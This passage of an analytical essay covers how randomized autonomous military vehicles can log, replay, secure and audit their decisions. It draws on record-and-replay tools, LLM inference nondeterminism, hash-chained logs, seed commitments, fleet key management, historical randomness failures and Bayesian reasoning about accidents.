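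Timing is one reason a replay can differ from the original run. Many robots run on Robot Operating System 2 (ROS 2), a framework in which separate programs send each other messages. *One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a planner that issues a command every 20 milliseconds, using the latest objects that a detector has found in camera images. In one run, the command at 40 milliseconds uses image 3. In another run with identical inputs, the detector takes slightly longer, so the planner uses image 2. If a pedestrian first appears in image 3, the planner has information about the pedestrian for that command only in the first run. Even if the random generator produces the same number both times, the planner applies it to different options.

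Even the programs' start times can matter. *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (2026) points out that the offset between two timers in ROS 2 depends on startup delays.

In *RSLCPP*, Sagmeister, Weinmann and colleagues (2026) measured how much this can change a result. They repeatedly played the same recorded laser scans to a program that estimates a vehicle's position. Under ordinary ROS 2, the error varied noticeably from run to run on two processors and stayed the same on a third. On the weakest processor, the program lost track of the vehicle. When they forced the software to handle messages in a fixed order, every run on every processor gave the same result. Their method runs everything in a single thread, which is fine in a laboratory, but they don't intend it for a vehicle in service.

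Huang and colleagues describe a fix that designers could build into the vehicle's software. Each component reads its inputs and releases its results at set times, however quickly it finishes. In their example, the detector's result always comes out 25 milliseconds after its image arrives. The vehicle reacts a little later than it could, and the designers have to be sure that no computation takes longer than its allotted time. If they can't accept the delay, they can at least log which image the planner used for each command, so that investigators can give the planner the same image in a replay.

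### Rounding and batch size

Computers round numbers after each step, so the order of an addition can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding a second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,230, it gets 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports an extreme case in which adding eight numbers in various orders gave 102 different totals.

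A language model's answer to one user can depend on how busy the server is. The server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the software chooses how to split long sums among the graphics processor's cores partly by the size of the batch. The processor gives the same answer every time if it gets exactly the same work. The lab found that the popular explanation for varying output, that the cores finish in an unpredictable order, isn't the main cause.

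The lab gave a large model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The model was set to always choose the likeliest next token (a word or part of one), so no randomness was intended. It still produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City". When the lab changed the software to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same.

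That cost speed. On a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 55, or 42 after some improvement. Later work has made repeatability cheaper:

- The makers of SGLang, a program for running language models, cut the extra cost from about 62 percent to 34, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026).
- Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, found that if one request in a batch of 11 needed repeatable output, SGLang's deterministic mode slowed all 11, and total output fell by 56 percent. Their own system runs at full speed, rechecks the tokens in blocks of fixed size and redoes any that differ. More than half of the requests needed nothing redone.
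- Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, fill up each batch with dummy entries so that its size never changes while the model is generating. They also attach the random generator's state to the request instead of its place in the batch, so a request that moves still gets the same random numbers.
- Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, fix the layout of the batch only for requests that need it. One version added less than 1 percent to the time that ordinary batching takes.

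*Vosti* (2026) proves in advance, under stated assumptions, that the software gives each request the same output whatever else is in the batch.

These studies concern language models, but a vehicle could have the same problem if its model processes images from six cameras together and one camera drops out. The closest result is probably from Qi and colleagues, who looked at 188 requests that asked a model to choose a function for other software to run. Changing the batch changed the chosen function call in two of them. They also found that the output varied on Nvidia's H100 processor even when the model handled one request at a time, until they switched off one component.

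Rounding can also change the result of a deliberately random choice. If the model's probability for road A is 0.285714 in the field and 0.285715 in the replay, the choices differ only when the random number falls between these values, which happens once in a million draws. A system that draws 10,000 times a sortie would then have a mismatch in about 1 percent of sorties. Logging the computed probabilities solves this, because investigators can check the draw against them without running the model again.

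Zhao and colleagues don't promise the same output on different hardware or with a different software version. An army that wants to replay decisions years later should therefore keep a working computer of each type it has fielded, with its software unchanged.

### Tools that record a whole program

Engineers can also use general tools that record everything entering a program. The best documented is rr, which Mozilla's developers built to find bugs in the Firefox browser. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) explains how it works. Most processor instructions give the same result when given the same inputs, so rr records only what can vary between runs, mainly the data the operating system passes to the program and the points at which it interrupts the program. During replay, rr supplies the same data and interrupts the program at the same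 points. It runs only one thread at a time to keep threads from racing each other.

Recording made four of the five test programs take between 1.49 and 1.79 times as long to run. The fifth, which normally keeps many processor cores busy, took 7.85 times as long. Suppose a planner needs 15 milliseconds of computing in each 20-millisecond cycle. With the slowdown measured for the first four programs, it would need 22 to 27 milliseconds, which is more than the cycle allows, so the vehicle would need a faster processor or a recording method that slows the planner less.

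The tool blocks direct access to the graphics processor, so it can't record a vision model that runs there. It could still record a separate planning program that receives the vision model's results as messages. It also can't intercept the CPU instruction that produces hardware random numbers. O'Callahan and colleagues found only one common piece of software that used this instruction, and they patched it. A military program that used the instruction directly would break the replay unless its designers logged the random values themselves.

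Such tools also need upkeep. According to a user's report on Red Hat Bugzilla, newer versions of Linux stopped rr from recording any program with threads until its developers fixed the problem in April 2026. Hardware support can also expand. The current installation notes for rr list some ARM processors, which the 2017 report had ruled out. A test team should therefore record and replay a sample sortie after every software update, before relying on the tool.

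### Replay, redrawing and simulation

Suppose the vehicle took road A and drove into an ambush. Investigators can use the log in three ways, and it is easy to overstate what each one shows.

The first is exact replay, with the same software, inputs and random values. If the output matches the log at every step, investigators can stop the software at any point and see how it reached its decision. They may find, for example, that it had registered both roads as open and drew a number below 2/7. But they can't learn how likely that draw was from a replay, because it only repeats the one draw. If the output doesn't match, they have only a similar run, and the first difference shows where to look for something missing from the log.

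Investigators can estimate how likely road A was by restoring the software to its state just before the choice and letting it choose again with new seeds. After 10,000 redraws, the share of A will usually be within one percentage point of the true probability. A share of about 29 percent would agree with the approved 2/7, while about 50 percent would mean that the policy had changed. If the vehicle picks A every time, chance played no part in the choice, perhaps because the cameras had reported B as blocked. None of these results is enough on its own to establish a fault.

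If the software computes explicit probabilities, reading them from the log is quicker than redrawing. Redrawing is most useful when a choice results from many small random steps, as it does in some path planners. Rare options take many redraws to find, just as rare failures take many test runs. For example, it takes about 30,000 redraws to have a 95 percent chance of seeing an option with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

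The investigators also have to state which draws they repeated. If the vehicle also chose its departure time at random, redrawing only the road gives the probability of A for a vehicle that left at that hour. The probability of meeting that ambush at all may have been much smaller. A tool like rr can take investigators to the right moment but can't continue from there with a different random number, because it only has data for the path the program took. The designers therefore need to provide a way to load the saved state and choose again.

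The third possibility is to simulate what would have happened if the vehicle had taken road B. The log covers little of this, because the cameras filmed road A and nobody recorded what was on B that morning, so the simulator has to supply the traffic, the pedestrians and the enemy. The vehicle gets through on B every time if the simulator's designers assume that the enemy had only one ambush team, but never if they add a second team there. Even 10,000 runs can establish only what follows from the designers' assumptions, not whether those assumptions are correct.

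The prediction is more reliable over short periods. Applied Intuition, which sells simulation tools for autonomous vehicles, warns that simulations built from driving logs can become inaccurate when the simulated vehicle strays too far from the real one's path. The log contains nearly all the data needed to simulate whether swerving left half a second before a collision would have avoided a parked truck. If the obstacle was a pedestrian, someone would also have to guess which way the pedestrian would have moved.

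### How much data one sortie produces

A rough estimate for a one-hour sortie might be based on six high-definition cameras recording 20 frames a second, a laser scanner measuring 1.3 million points a second, 1,000 messages a second between programs, and 100 random draws a second.

| Record | Data for one hour |
|---|---|
| Camera images, uncompressed | 2.7 terabytes |
| Camera images as ordinary compressed video | 27 gigabytes |
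| Laser scans | 75 gigabytes |
| Messages and commands, with times and order | 0.2 gigabytes |
| Random draws, with their probabilities | 12 megabytes |

The random draws take up less than 1/200,000 of the space of the raw images, so limited storage doesn't justify leaving them out. A weapon covered by the record-keeping rules in the Senate's draft bill could easily store them.

Images are the main difficulty because ordinary video compression discards detail, and a model may react differently to the compressed picture. One solution is to compress the images before the vehicle's software uses them, so that the log contains exactly what the software used, though this may make the vehicle's perception slightly worse. Alternatively, the vehicle can keep compressed video of the whole trip and store raw images, which take up about 45 gigabytes a minute, only for the minute around each important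 decision.

### Missing, lost and altered logs

Investigators can still answer some questions from an incomplete log. If it contains the probabilities and the random draw but not the images, they can check whether the choice followed from the probabilities, but not whether the probabilities suited the situation. If it contains only the generator's key and the trip number, they can recompute the random number but not the options the software applied it to.

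The vehicle may burn, sink or be captured, and its record may be lost with it. A supply vehicle could carry a recorder built to survive a crash, as aircraft do. The base can also keep the key, so that it can recompute the random number for any trip. Before leaving, the vehicle can send the base a record of its options, their probabilities and its choice, which takes less than 100 bytes. Both copies need protection from the enemy, and a vehicle that must stay silent on the road may have to send everything before it departs.

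People with something to hide may alter a log. Engineers can make this detectable with a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Any change to the data changes the code, and nobody can practically construct different data with the same code. In a hash chain, each entry's code also covers the code before it:

*h*(*n*) = hash of *h*(*n* − 1) and entry *n*

If someone changes entry 50, its code no longer matches, and neither does any code after it. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate the chain from entry 50 onward, so the vehicle has to send the latest code somewhere out of that person's reach. Sending one code a minute uses about 2 kilobytes of data an hour. Entries recorded after the vehicle last sent a code remain unprotected, and these may include the final seconds before a crash.

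The seed needs the same treatment before the sortie. Otherwise, an officer who deliberately sent the vehicle down road A could later search for a seed that makes the choice look random. Two seeds in seven produce A on the first draw, so the officer would need to try only three or four on average. If the unit deposits a hash of a long random seed with an independent party before the vehicle leaves, nobody can substitute another seed afterward.

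A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the vehicle recorded it. If a faulty camera showed an occupied street as empty, the chain will preserve that error, and investigators will need a witness or data from another sensor to discover it.

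## Keeping the random sequence secret from an adversary

The seed that lets investigators replay a trip would also let an enemy predict it. The route game shows how much that matters. An enemy who knows only the 2/7 odds can't push the average loss above 2.9. An enemy who knows each draw waits on the right road every time, for a loss of 10 on road A or 4 on road B, and the average becomes

(2/7 × 10) + (5/7 × 4) = 40/7, or about 5.7.

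Always taking road B loses only 4. A leaked seed therefore makes the random policy worse than having no random policy at all.

If the enemy knows the draw on a share *q* of trips, the average loss is (20/7)(1 + *q*), which passes 4 when *q* reaches 0.4. The 2/7 policy is still the best choice below that threshold, but above it the vehicle should take B every day.

The unit may be slow to notice a leak. With both sides at equilibrium, the vehicle meets an ambush on 59 percent of trips, so six ambushes in a row would suggest a leak, because that would happen by chance only about 4 percent of the time. But a patient enemy can avoid such a streak by ignoring most trips and using the seed only when the cargo is valuable enough.

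### Good statistics without secrecy

The toy generator from the previous section would get a perfect score on a frequency test over a full cycle. But only one of its 49 possible seeds produces a sequence that starts with roads B, A, B, B, so an enemy who knows the formula and sees that pattern can predict every trip from the fifth day on.

The Mersenne Twister, which Matsumoto and Nishimura published in 1998 and which Python's standard random module uses, has the same weakness on a larger scale. Its sequence takes 2^19937 − 1 steps to repeat and passes most statistical tests. The generator stores 624 numbers and produces each output by scrambling one of them in a way that anyone can reverse. Anyone who sees 624 full outputs in a row can therefore reconstruct the stored numbers and compute every later output.

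An enemy could not recover the state of a Mersenne Twister by watching one vehicle's daily trips, because each choice of road reveals much less than a full output. But the same generator may also supply numbers that are easier to observe. If it gives each radio message a random 32-bit label and the vehicle sends ten messages a second, an enemy who can read the labels will have 624 of them in just over a minute, which is enough to recover the state.

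Short seeds are a more common problem. A 32-bit seed is unsafe with any generator because it has only about 4.3 billion possible values, and an enemy with a copy of the software can try them all on an ordinary computer within a day or so. Typically, about 55 percent of the remaining seeds are consistent with each new trip the enemy observes, so after 45 daily trips the right one is usually the only one left.

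### Generators that resist prediction

A random number generator is cryptographic if its past outputs, no matter how many an adversary collects, give no practical help in predicting the next one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes approved designs in its SP 800-90 series. Part A covers the algorithms, part B the sources of physical noise that supply their seeds, and part C how to combine the two. The algorithms in part A use either hash functions or block ciphers, which scramble fixed-size blocks of data under a secret key.

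One of them, HMAC_DRBG, keeps a secret key *K* and a value *V* in memory. For each block of output it computes

*V* ← HMAC(*K*, *V*)

and releases the new *V*. HMAC is a hash that also depends on a key. *Performance of NIST DRBGs* rates this as probably the sanest of the designs on paper. Another, CTR_DRBG, encrypts a counter with a block cipher such as AES, the most widely used one. It resembles the counter-based generators that suit replay so well, but it uses a full-strength cipher where some of those use a faster, weaker scramble.

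NIST's designs offer security strengths from 112 to 256 bits, according to its *SP 800-90A* slides. At 128 bits, a billion computers each trying a billion keys a second would need about 10 trillion years to try every key.

The standard also covers *backtracking resistance*, which means that an enemy who gets hold of the generator's memory still can't work out earlier outputs. The toy generator lacks it. Someone who finds the number 4 in its memory can subtract 3, multiply by 43 and take the remainder after dividing by 49 to get 43, the previous number. HMAC_DRBG protects earlier outputs by replacing its key after every request, using a calculation that nobody can practically reverse.

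*Prediction resistance* protects outputs generated after an enemy has stolen the generator's memory. The generator has to take in enough fresh randomness at once, because the enemy can repeat any calculation that uses only the stolen memory. If the generator adds 8 random bits and then sends out a 32-bit label, the enemy can try all 256 possibilities and see which one produces that label. Replaying a run then requires every fresh value as well as the first seed, so the vehicle has to log each one.

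### Keys for a fleet

Suppose 50 vehicles each make one trip a day for 100 days, and the enemy captures one vehicle on day 30. What the enemy learns depends on which keys it was carrying. The table covers the case where every draw also depends on the vehicle's number and the date, and the base doesn't change its keys after the capture.

| Keys on each vehicle | Trips revealed up to day 30 | Later trips revealed |
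|---|---|---|
| One key for the whole fleet and deployment | 1,500 | 3,430 |
| One fleet key, with a one-way update each night | 50 | 3,430 |
| A separate key per vehicle for the whole deployment | 30 | 0 |
| A separate key per vehicle and day | 1 | 0 |

In a one-way update, the vehicle replaces its key with a hash of that key and erases the old one. An enemy who captures the vehicle cannot recover earlier keys from the current one, but can compute later keys. If the base needs three days to notice the capture and replace a shared key, the enemy can predict 147 trips by the other 49 vehicles. If the enemy has enough teams to act on these predictions, the extra loss of 2.9 per trip adds up to 420, equal to the loss from 42 ambushes on road A.

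Giving each vehicle its own key for the whole deployment is nearly as secure as changing the key daily when the vehicle is captured, because a captured vehicle makes no more trips. But if a mechanic secretly copies the key on day 30 and leaves the vehicle in service, the mechanic learns its next 70 trips, compared with only one if the key changes daily.

The base can calculate the daily keys from a master key:

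key = HMAC(master key, vehicle number and date)

Nobody can work back from a daily key to the master. It would be a mistake to store the master on every vehicle so that a crew cut off from the base can make its own keys, because one capture would then reveal everything, as in the first row of the table. Loading a week of daily keys before a long trip would be safer. The base could also do without a master and generate 5,000 unrelated keys, which take up only 160 kilobytes.

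For a choice made only once, at departure, the base can pick the road at random and send the vehicle out with that road but no key. Picking later gives the enemy less time to steal the result. For a weapon, however, the duty of precautions favors picking early so that a person can check the option before an attack, and the result must then stay secret for longer. Swerves and other random choices made on the move still need an onboard generator.

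Vehicles can also erase their keys when captured, for instance when a sensor detects someone opening the case. Such sensors give false alarms, and an enemy might trigger them on purpose. If the vehicle then falls back on road B every day, the enemy has made its route predictable. An onboard noise source avoids this because the vehicle can generate a new seed. Erasure would also destroy evidence, so the base or the investigators need their own copy of whatever the vehicle erases.

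### When secret randomness failed

Eddie Tipton, the information security director of the association that ran the US lottery game Hot Lotto, wrote the software that drew its numbers and hid code in it. On three dates a year, if the weekday and hour also matched, this code made the draw predictable enough to cover with a few hundred tickets. Tipton bought a winning ticket worth about $16.5 million for the draw of December 29, 2010, but the lottery never paid out. He pleaded guilty in 2017.

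An outside laboratory had certified the generator. Its numbers were fine on all but three dates a year, so an output test on a randomly chosen date had less than a 1 percent chance of falling on one of them. Investigators in Wisconsin later set a recovered copy of the software to the date of a suspicious 2007 draw there, and it produced the winning numbers. Reading the code could have exposed the problem, and a rule that no single person supplies both the software and the seed could have prevented it.

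The random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG had a design flaw. NIST approved it in 2006 as one of four generators in the first version of its standard. It depends on two published constants, and in 2007 Shumow and Ferguson, then at Microsoft, showed that whoever chose them could hold a secret number that makes it possible to predict the generator's later output from about 32 bytes. News reports in September 2013, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, suggested that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had planted such a weakness. NIST immediately advised against using the algorithm and dropped it from its draft the next April, according to a press release reprinted by Dark Reading (2014). NIST published the final revision of the standard in 2015.

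The same year, the network company Juniper found unauthorized code in its firewalls. Someone had replaced one of the Dual_EC constants, which would have let the intruder decrypt traffic. Someone else can take over a back door, and the generator's output looks equally random whoever holds the key. A state that buys a weapon with deliberately random behavior from abroad should therefore ask where the generator's constants came from rather than rely on a certificate of compliance.

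The third failure was an accident. In 2006 a maintainer of Debian, a version of Linux, removed some lines of code that fed randomness into the system's cryptographic generator, because a checking tool had flagged them. Practically the only seed left was a process number with about 32,768 possible values, and nobody noticed until 2008. If a supply vehicle used a seed like that, an adversary could usually work it out after watching 25 trips. The generator's algorithm worked correctly throughout, so a reviewer has to trace where the seed comes from as well as check the algorithm.

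### Logs that only investigators can read

An enemy who obtains a complete log can learn where the vehicle went and how it decides. It is safe to publish the odds of the route game, but a real log also shows what makes the vehicle change routes, such as the crowds that cause the safety monitor to switch it to road B.

Encrypting the log is better than deleting it, which would also protect the policy but would leave nobody able to tell an unlucky draw from a fault. The investigating body makes a public key that encrypts and a private key that decrypts, and the vehicle carries only the public one. For each sortie, the vehicle makes a new AES key, encrypts the log with it, encrypts the AES key with the public key, and erases the unencrypted copies. After that, neither the vehicle nor anyone who captures it can read the log.

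All the secrecy now rests on the private key. The body can split it by a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the secret is 42. Someone picks a random slope, say 17, and gives three people the points on the line 42 + 17*x* at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 59, 76 and 93. Any two can find the line and so recover 42. For instance, the first two compute 2 × 59 − 76. One point alone is useless, because lines through it can start from any number. (Real schemes do this with remainders after division by a large prime, so that the size of a share gives nothing away.)

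How many people it should take is a trade-off. If each holder independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking a share and a 5 percent chance of losing it, the schemes compare like this:

| Scheme | Chance that the key leaks | Chance that nobody can read the log |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1% | 5% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| All three of three | 0.0001% | 14% |

Requiring two of three shares is better on both counts than relying on a single holder. It also stops any one holder from blocking an inquiry, which matters if that holder is the command under investigation. Giving all three shares to officers under the same general would defeat the purpose.

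### Committing to a seed in advance

A unit can deposit a hash of its seed before a sortie so that nobody can swap the seed afterward. Cryptographers call this a commitment. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey et al., 2017) proposed commitments for public decisions that involve chance, such as a visa lottery.

A commitment to a short seed does not keep the seed secret, because an adversary who sees the hash of a 32-bit seed can hash every possible seed until one matches. The unit should therefore hash the seed together with 256 random bits and reveal both later.

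The second is that a commitment proves only that the seed didn't change. An officer who wants the vehicle on road A can still search for a seed that gives A and then commit to that one. The remedy is to involve a second party:

1. The unit picks a random number *u* and deposits a hash of *u* and the padding with an inspector.
2. The inspector replies with a random number *v*.
3. The vehicle uses a hash of *u* and *v* together as its seed.
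4. After an incident, the unit reveals *u* and the padding, and the inspector checks both the hash and the draw.

The unit can't control the result because it fixed *u* before seeing *v*. The inspector doesn't know *u*, so it can't control the result or leak the route. The unit could still claim to have lost *u* if revealing it would be awkward, so it should also deposit an encrypted copy that the holders of the split key can open. To stop the unit from abandoning a seed and starting again, the inspector should number each exchange and count the ones that led to no sortie.

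If each trip has its own seed, investigators can examine the seed for one day without exposing the others. A hash tree keeps the amount of data needed for this small. The unit combines the hashes of a year's seeds in pairs and repeats this with the results until one hash is left, which it deposits. To prove that a seed was in the tree, the unit reveals that seed and nine other hashes, about 300 bytes in all. For step 2, the inspector still supplies a separate *v* before each trip.

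Kroll and colleagues also suggested zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a decision followed from a committed rule and seed without revealing either. Today's methods can easily prove that a hidden number fell below 2/7, but proving what a large vision model output for a camera image takes vastly more computing. For now, people with access to the decrypted log will have to check the vision model's output.

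### What the discoveries of late 2026 mean for old logs

An adversary who can't read an encrypted log today can store it and try to decrypt it later. NSA (2026) warned on December 2 that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose. Computer scientist Steven Bellovin notes in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the agency has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more. Re-encrypting the log with a stronger algorithm doesn't protect copies an adversary already has.

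*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out that many people confused two separate pieces of news that arrived within three days. On November 30, Anthropic published an attack on structured lattices, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's main standards for encryption and signatures designed to resist quantum computers. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers found that the new attack needs vastly more computation against these standards than older attacks, which are themselves far from feasible, but the panel expects the new attack to improve. NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards and wants organizations to adopt them faster.

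The other news is more worrying for logs, and much less of it is public. On December 2, US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and didn't name the affected systems (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the NSA's list of methods to replace that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The inference is careful but unconfirmed. These curves protect a large share of internet traffic.

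If it's right, the weak point in the scheme above is the public key that protects each sortie's AES key. An enemy who recorded a log as it was radioed to base could break the elliptic curve, recover the AES key and read the whole log. AES looks sound. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a faster attack on a reduced version of AES-128, with 7 of its 10 rounds. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) explains that the attack still needs an impractical amount of data. AES-256 has 14 rounds. The seed commitments and one-way key updates need only a hash function, and nothing made public so far points to a problem in that part of the scheme.

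For new logs, the sensible choice is to encrypt the contents with AES-256 and protect the key with ML-KEM at its highest level, combined with a second method of a different kind so that an enemy has to break both. CIRG recommends both the highest level and such combinations. An army that distrusts all public-key methods can avoid them by having investigators load a secret starting key into the vehicle and keep a copy. The vehicle encrypts each entry with the current key, then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old one. Someone who captures the vehicle can't read earlier entries, but anyone who copied the starting key can read every entry.

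Some parts of a log need to stay secret for longer than others. The route a vehicle took is worthless to an enemy by the next day, as long as each trip has its own seed. The images and decision rules stay useful to an enemy for as long as the fleet uses similar software, perhaps 20 years. It makes sense to encrypt the routes under separate keys from the images and rules, and to avoid sending the images and rules by radio. An executive order from June gives US agencies until 2030 to change how they exchange keys on their most important systems. An army that waits until then will have sent more than three years of logs that an enemy may be able to decrypt well before the information in them stops being useful.

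An enemy that breaks the signature method can forge a software update and replace the generator or the policy, though it can't use the broken method to read anything. The NSA warns that the parts of a device that check such signatures may be hard or impossible to update after purchase. A buyer ordering a vehicle now should therefore choose the signature method before the log format, which a later update can still change.

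## Telling an unlucky draw from a design defect

Suppose the supply vehicle turns into a narrow market lane and injures a trader. The approved distribution gave the lane 1 chance in 10,000 per sortie, and to keep the numbers simple, every trip down it hurts someone. An investigation board has five explanations to consider:

- an unlucky draw, in which the software followed a sound approved distribution and the rare option came up
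- faulty software, which departed from the approved distribution, for example by giving the lane 1 chance in 100
- a bad approval, in which the software did what the authority had accepted, but the authority should not have accepted it
- misuse, in which the unit sent the vehicle out in conditions that the approval didn't cover
- tampering, in which someone deliberately changed the software, the seed, the sensor inputs or the log.

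More than one can be true of the same accident. Different evidence separates each pair:

| Pair | Evidence that separates them |
|---|---|
| Unlucky draw or faulty software | Whether redraws from the saved state match the approved probabilities |
| Unlucky draw or bad approval | Whether a safer design was available at the time of approval |
| Unlucky draw or misuse | The place, time, weather and users, compared with the approved conditions |
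| Unlucky draw or tampering | Whether the seed, software and log match the hashes deposited earlier |
| Faulty software or bad approval | Whether the lane's probability in the software matches the approval |
| Faulty software or misuse | Whether the wrong probabilities also appear under approved conditions |
| Faulty software or tampering | Whether the fault was in the official release or only in the installed copy, and who put it there |
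| Bad approval or misuse | Whether the approval permitted this use |
| Bad approval or tampering | Whether the lane was on the approved list or someone added it later |
| Misuse or tampering | Whether the unit openly chose the conditions or someone faked the inputs or records |

### How much one accident proves

Suppose the board has ruled out misuse and tampering and wants to know whether the software is faulty. Before the accident, the board would have put the chance of a fault at 5 percent, perhaps because one in 20 past updates had introduced one.

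Among a million such vehicles on their first sortie, 500 of the 50,000 with the fault would take the lane, as would 95 of the 950,000 sound ones. So 500 of the 595 vehicles in the lane would have the fault, and seeing a vehicle take the lane raises the chance that it is faulty from 5 percent to 84 percent.

This is Bayes' rule, which is easier to use with odds:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if faulty) / P(evidence if sound)

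Before the accident, the odds that the system had the fault were 1 to 19. The accident is 100 times as likely with the fault as without it, so the odds become 100 to 19.

The probability that there was a fault, given the accident, depends heavily on the starting figure. A starting figure of 1 percent rises to 50 percent after the accident, while 0.1 percent rises to only 9 percent, so the board should say where its figure comes from. Acceptance tests for a limit this low would almost certainly have revealed a fault that makes the lane 100 times as likely on every sortie. The 5 percent must therefore mostly cover faults that arose after the tests or that the test conditions missed.

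Each clean sortie multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.9999, or about 0.99. If the accident followed 1,999 clean sorties, the odds of a fault are

(1/19) × 100 × (0.99/0.9999)^1999,

or about 1 in 80 million. If it came on about the 464th sortie, the accident and the clean record cancel out, and the chance is still 5 percent. Sorties with an earlier version of the software don't count.

### Faults that appear only in rare conditions

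A long clean record is much weaker evidence against a fault that acts only occasionally. Suppose the fault makes the system more likely to choose the lane only in fog with the bridge out, conditions that occur on 1 sortie in 500, and the accident happened on such a sortie. Only about four of the 1,999 clean sorties could have revealed the fault. If the board again starts with a 5 percent probability of a fault, it ends at about 83 percent, almost the same as for an accident on the first sortie.

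In 1991, a Patriot air-defense battery with a fault of this kind failed to intercept a Scud missile, which hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. The Register (2004) quotes the congressional auditors' finding that a software problem in the weapons control computer was responsible. A small timing error grew for as long as the computer ran without a restart, and this one had been running for about 100 hours. Shorter test runs would have missed the fault, no matter how many were done.

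But every accident happens in some rare combination of conditions, such as light rain on a Tuesday with the fuel tank half empty. Anyone who wants to blame a fault can pick a combination that makes the clean record irrelevant. So the board should test the suspected conditions directly, by having the software choose repeatedly with fog and the bridge out. About 460 clean runs would bring the chance of the fault back down to 5 percent. If the fault is real, it has a 99 percent chance of showing up by then.

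### Mistakes with clusters and p-values

Police and courts face a similar problem when an unusual number of patients die under one nurse's care. Green, Gill and colleagues (2022) advise on such cases in *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, a report for the Royal Statistical Society. They leave it to others to decide whether the advice fits other fields, but most of it seems to apply to a fleet of vehicles designed to behave randomly.

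One mistake is to count only the cluster that drew attention. If 1,000 events fall at random over a year, the chance that some day has eight or more is over 93 percent, though for any particular day it is under 1 percent. Suppose an army has 100 units with sound vehicles, each making 1,000 sorties a year. A particular unit has about a 0.5 percent chance of two or more accidents, but the chance that at least one of the 100 units does is 37 percent. A board that opens an inquiry because one unit had two accidents, and then looks only at that unit, will think its record is remarkable. If all the units use the same software, the board should count their accidents together. A sound fleet would have about 10 accidents in 100,000 sorties, and one with the fault on every sortie would have about 1,000.

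The count can be biased. Green and colleagues warn that experts who know whom the police suspect may be more likely to call a death suspicious if it happened on that person's shift. An engineer who distrusts one software version could likewise record a scraped fence as an accident for that version and ignore it for another. Conscientious nurses may also have more deaths recorded on their shifts because they find them sooner. Similarly, a unit that reports everything may look more dangerous than one that reports little.

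Another mistake is to combine *p-values* by multiplying them. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if only chance is at work. Dutch courts convicted the nurse Lucia de Berk of murdering patients after a criminologist testified that the chance of so many deaths on her shifts was 1 in 342 million. The criminologist had multiplied the p-values from three hospitals. The same method would give ten vehicles with ordinary records, each with a p-value of one half, a combined figure of about 1 in 1,000. Statisticians later objected to the data and the model as well, and the real chance may have been as high as 1 in 25. A court acquitted de Berk in 2010.

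Even a correct p-value is not the probability that the software is free of faults. For an accident on the vehicle's first sortie, the p-value is 1 in 10,000, which someone could easily misreport as a 99.99 percent chance that the software is faulty. With that same p-value, the actual chance was 84 percent under one starting assumption and 9 percent under another.

Evidence against chance also doesn't show which other explanation is right. When deaths seemed to rise on a ward for newborns in England, people suspected the staff. A statistician dated the increase, and a doctor recognized the date as the day the hospital had changed its supplier of milk formula. A board that considers only bad luck and faulty software could similarly blame the software when the cause was, for example, a new roadblock diverting traffic into the market.

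### Two faulty lotteries

On December 1, 1969, US officials drew 366 capsules, one for each possible birthday, to decide the order in which they would draft young men. Men born late in the year tended to get early places. Starr (1997), in *Nonrandom Risk*, reports that 109 of the 183 dates in the second half of the year came up in the first half of the drawing, compared with 74 of the 183 earlier dates. The chi-square statistic is 13.4, which a fair drawing would reach less than once in 2,000 times.

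Any particular order of 366 dates is extremely improbable, so the improbability of the order drawn is not by itself evidence of a defect. The case against this drawing is strong because the way officials filled the box explains the pattern. Fienberg (1971), in *Randomization and Social Affairs*, quotes a newspaper account of the procedure. Officials put in January's capsules, pushed February's in with them, and continued month by month, so they mixed January's 11 times and December's only once. An officer shook the box and carried it up three flights of stairs. Nobody stirred the capsules after pouring them into the bowl, and people mostly picked from the top. The 1940 draft lottery had also suffered from poor mixing.

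Officials also drew the letters of the alphabet that day, to rank men who shared a birthday. Only three of the first 13 letters drawn came from the first half of the alphabet, and Starr asks readers whether that is significant. A fair drawing would produce three or fewer about once in 120 times. But someone who looks through 50 unrelated patterns has a 35 percent chance of finding at least one this unlikely, so a result from a test chosen after seeing the data is weak evidence. The remedy is to write the test down and then apply it to new draws. The birthday test shows no bias in the next year's lottery, which officials had redesigned.

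The visa lottery for 2012 failed more completely. Each year the United States gives up to 50,000 visas, in random order, to people from countries that send few immigrants. It received almost 15 million petitions for the 2012 lottery. Soon after the State Department posted the results on May 1, 2011, people complained that nearly all the winners had applied on the first two days of the 30-day entry period. The department took the results down on May 5 and voided them on May 13.

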